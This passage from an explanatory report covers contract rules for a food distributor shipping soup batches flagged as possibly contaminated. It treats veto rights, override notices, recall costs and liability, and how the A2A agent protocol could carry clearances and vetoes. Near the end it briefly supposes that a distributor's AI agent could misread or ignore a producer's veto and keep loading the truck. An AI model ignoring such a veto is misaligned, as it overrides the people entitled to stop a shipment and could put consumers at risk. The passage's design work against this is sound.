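| Conditions | No other batch from the same machine fails a test |
| Last chance to reverse | The depot sends the soup to shops at 06:00 |
| Contact | The duty manager's name and direct number |
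| Signature | The distributor's, over all the fields |

If another batch from the same machine fails a test overnight, the 0.5% estimate no longer holds and the producer can ask for the soup back. The message includes the deadline for reversing the shipment, so the producer's duty manager can see at once how urgent it is.

The warehouse system, not the shipping agent, sends the notice, and it will not open the gate until the notice is sent. If a fault lets a flagged batch leave without a notice, the distributor must send one within 15 minutes of finding out, even if some fields are still empty. Legal deadlines of several days would be too long because customers would have eaten the soup by then.

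The notice goes to the producer's duty manager by phone message and to a dedicated address that software monitors. The producer's system must confirm receipt within one minute, and a person must reply within 30 minutes to accept the decision, object with new evidence or ask the depot to hold the soup. Neither the receipt nor the reply counts as consent to the risk, because that would give the producer a reason not to answer.

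### What the companies can undo, and who pays

The cost of reversing a shipment rises at each stage:

| Where the soup is | How to reverse the shipment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| On the truck | Turn the truck round | $5,000 |
| At a supermarket's depot | Block the batch and return it | $40,000 |
| On shop shelves | Remove it before anybody buys it | $600,000 |
| In customers' homes | Recall it publicly | $5 million |

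The second row suggests a compromise. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, in which people can still intervene before a transaction becomes final. The companies could likewise move the soup to the depot during the retest and release it only after a clean result. If the journey takes eight of the 12 hours, the delay shrinks to four hours and costs $20,000. At an 8% risk, the expected cost is $20,000 + 0.08 × $40,000, or $23,200, compared with $60,000 for keeping the batch in the warehouse. Even at a 0.5% risk it is $20,200, less than the $25,000 expected loss from shipping without a hold.

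This works only if the depots hold the soup. At an 8% risk, the advantage disappears if the depots would mistakenly release a contaminated batch more than about 9% of the time. The supermarkets are not parties to the contract, so the distributor needs a separate agreement with them. Without one, the companies can only choose between holding the soup in the warehouse and shipping it normally.

The producer made the soup, so it normally pays for a recall, even when the distributor ships a low-risk batch and sends the notice on time. If the distributor ships despite a valid veto, the distributor pays instead. If it sends a notice late, it pays the cost added by the delay. For example, suppose turning the truck round when the notice was due would have cost $5,000, but the soup was on shop shelves by the time the notice arrived and the recall cost $600,000. The distributor owes the difference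 of $595,000. These rules divide costs only between the two companies and do not take away the claims of anyone who became ill.

The producer also pays at least part of the cost of the delays its vetoes cause. If it pays the full $60,000 and would bear the cost of a recall, it benefits from a veto only above the 1.2% threshold. If it pays half, it benefits above 0.6%. Charging half is reasonable if the companies want extra caution because people could be injured. It also makes a small producer less afraid to stop a dangerous batch.

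### Whether notices would be enough

The distributor might propose replacing the veto with a promise to report every override. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) discuss researchers who object to military uses of their work, and argue that disclosure achieves little without the power to stop an action. They say that responsibility gets lost among many organisations, that those who hold back lose out to less careful competitors, and that documenting a concern can replace acting on it.

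The paper illustrates the first point with a simple model. In a chain of *n* organisations, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1) ÷ n, where α reflects how well they coordinate. With α at 0.95, the share is about 13% for six organisations and 47.5% for two. The model simply assumes that a veto makes the share 100%, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

The paper's historical examples are better support. In the United States, an ethics board must approve research on people before it starts, and researchers cannot go ahead if the board refuses. Sahoo and colleagues credit these boards with preventing abuses like the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld treatment from men with syphilis. But the history does not show how much mandatory disclosure alone would have achieved.

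For the soup, disclosure combined with liability could achieve much of what a veto would. Suppose the distributor must pay the full $5 million for a recall if it ignores a warning, and must also pay the $60,000 cost of delay if it holds the soup. At an 8% risk, its expected loss from shipping is $400,000, so waiting is cheaper. But if the distributor can pay only $500,000 before it goes bankrupt, its expected loss is $40,000, and shipping becomes cheaper. It might also disbelieve the 8% estimate. The producer needs a veto for these cases, while a notice is enough for low-risk batches that the companies can still call back.

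### When a company uses its veto to bargain

A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. The producer could block harmless batches until the distributor accepts a higher price. Sato warns that an attacker who can trigger escalations can similarly stop all work on a matter, and requires software to limit how often an agent can escalate. A strict limit would be dangerous for food, because one broken machine can spoil ten batches in a day. If the producer could veto only three, the other seven might be shipped. An unusually high number of vetoes should instead prompt the expert to inspect the evidence while the batches stay blocked.

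Sahoo and colleagues recommend safeguards against abuse, including a narrow scope, triggers defined in advance, written reasons, appeals, expiry dates and protection from retaliation. Some of these safeguards work better than others in this case.

The listed grounds prevent a veto based on a vague worry, but the producer owns the thermometers and could adjust them. An independent laboratory should therefore take the retest sample itself, although a clean result would end the hold without making up for the delay. Written reasons are easy to invent, but the expert can later check them against the laboratory results.

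An appeal has to be fast because the soup can spoil. A university committee in one of the paper's examples has 30 days to decide on a veto, which would be too long here. The expert's one-hour deadline avoids that delay but leaves little time to examine complicated evidence. Expiry works only if the producer cannot immediately issue the same veto again, so a second veto on a batch requires new evidence.

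Making the producer pay for delays deters minor abuse. At $60,000 per veto, however, a producer that hoped to gain $2 million from a better contract could afford 33 bluffs. The companies could also track how often retests confirm the danger, but this takes time. If 8% of honest vetoes find contamination, 40 honest vetoes in a row still have a 3.6% chance of finding none. The contract should also forbid either company to lift a veto in exchange for a commercial concession, because messages offering such a deal would prove abuse much faster than statistics.

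The opposite danger is that the distributor could retaliate by ordering less from a producer that vetoes too often, and the producer might then stop reporting real problems. A clause can forbid retaliation, but orders could also fall for many innocent reasons. The producer would have a stronger case if orders fell after several vetoes while the distributor bought more from the producer's competitors.

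### What A2A can and cannot carry

The companies could exchange these messages through A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that lets different organisations' AI agents communicate. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026.

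Each agent publishes an *agent card* that describes what it can do and how to reach it. If the operator signs the card, the distributor can detect a forged address. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature does not show that the organisation behind the card deserves trust.

A2A organises work into tasks, and each task has a state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a technical reference, lists states such as working, completed, rejected, cancelled and waiting for more input, but none for a veto or an override. The companies could improvise a veto from the existing states. Before each shipment, the distributor's agent would send the producer's agent a task called "clear this batch". The producer's agent would complete the task if the producer had no objection, or reject it to veto the shipment. If a person had to decide, the agent would pause the task as "authorisation required".

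Ghumare explains that such a pause can travel up a chain of agents until it reaches a person, and that the pause gives nobody permission to act. But the current draft of A2A leaves its users to define what the resulting permission covers, how to express it, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity tools for agents, quotes the draft on this point. If the producer clears a batch at 6 pm and changes its mind at 6.20, the companies need their own rule for whether the clearance is still valid when the truck leaves at 6.40.

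A2A can also deliver the override notice, since an agent can send updates to an address its partner has registered. The protocol requires at least one delivery attempt and allows duplicates. The producer's system should therefore use the notice number to identify duplicates and avoid restarting the 30-minute deadline. If the attempt fails, the distributor still has to phone.

These messages do not physically stop a truck. An agent that receives a rejection could misread or ignore it and carry on loading. The gate should therefore read the producer's signed clearance or veto directly, without relying on the distributor's agent to pass it on.
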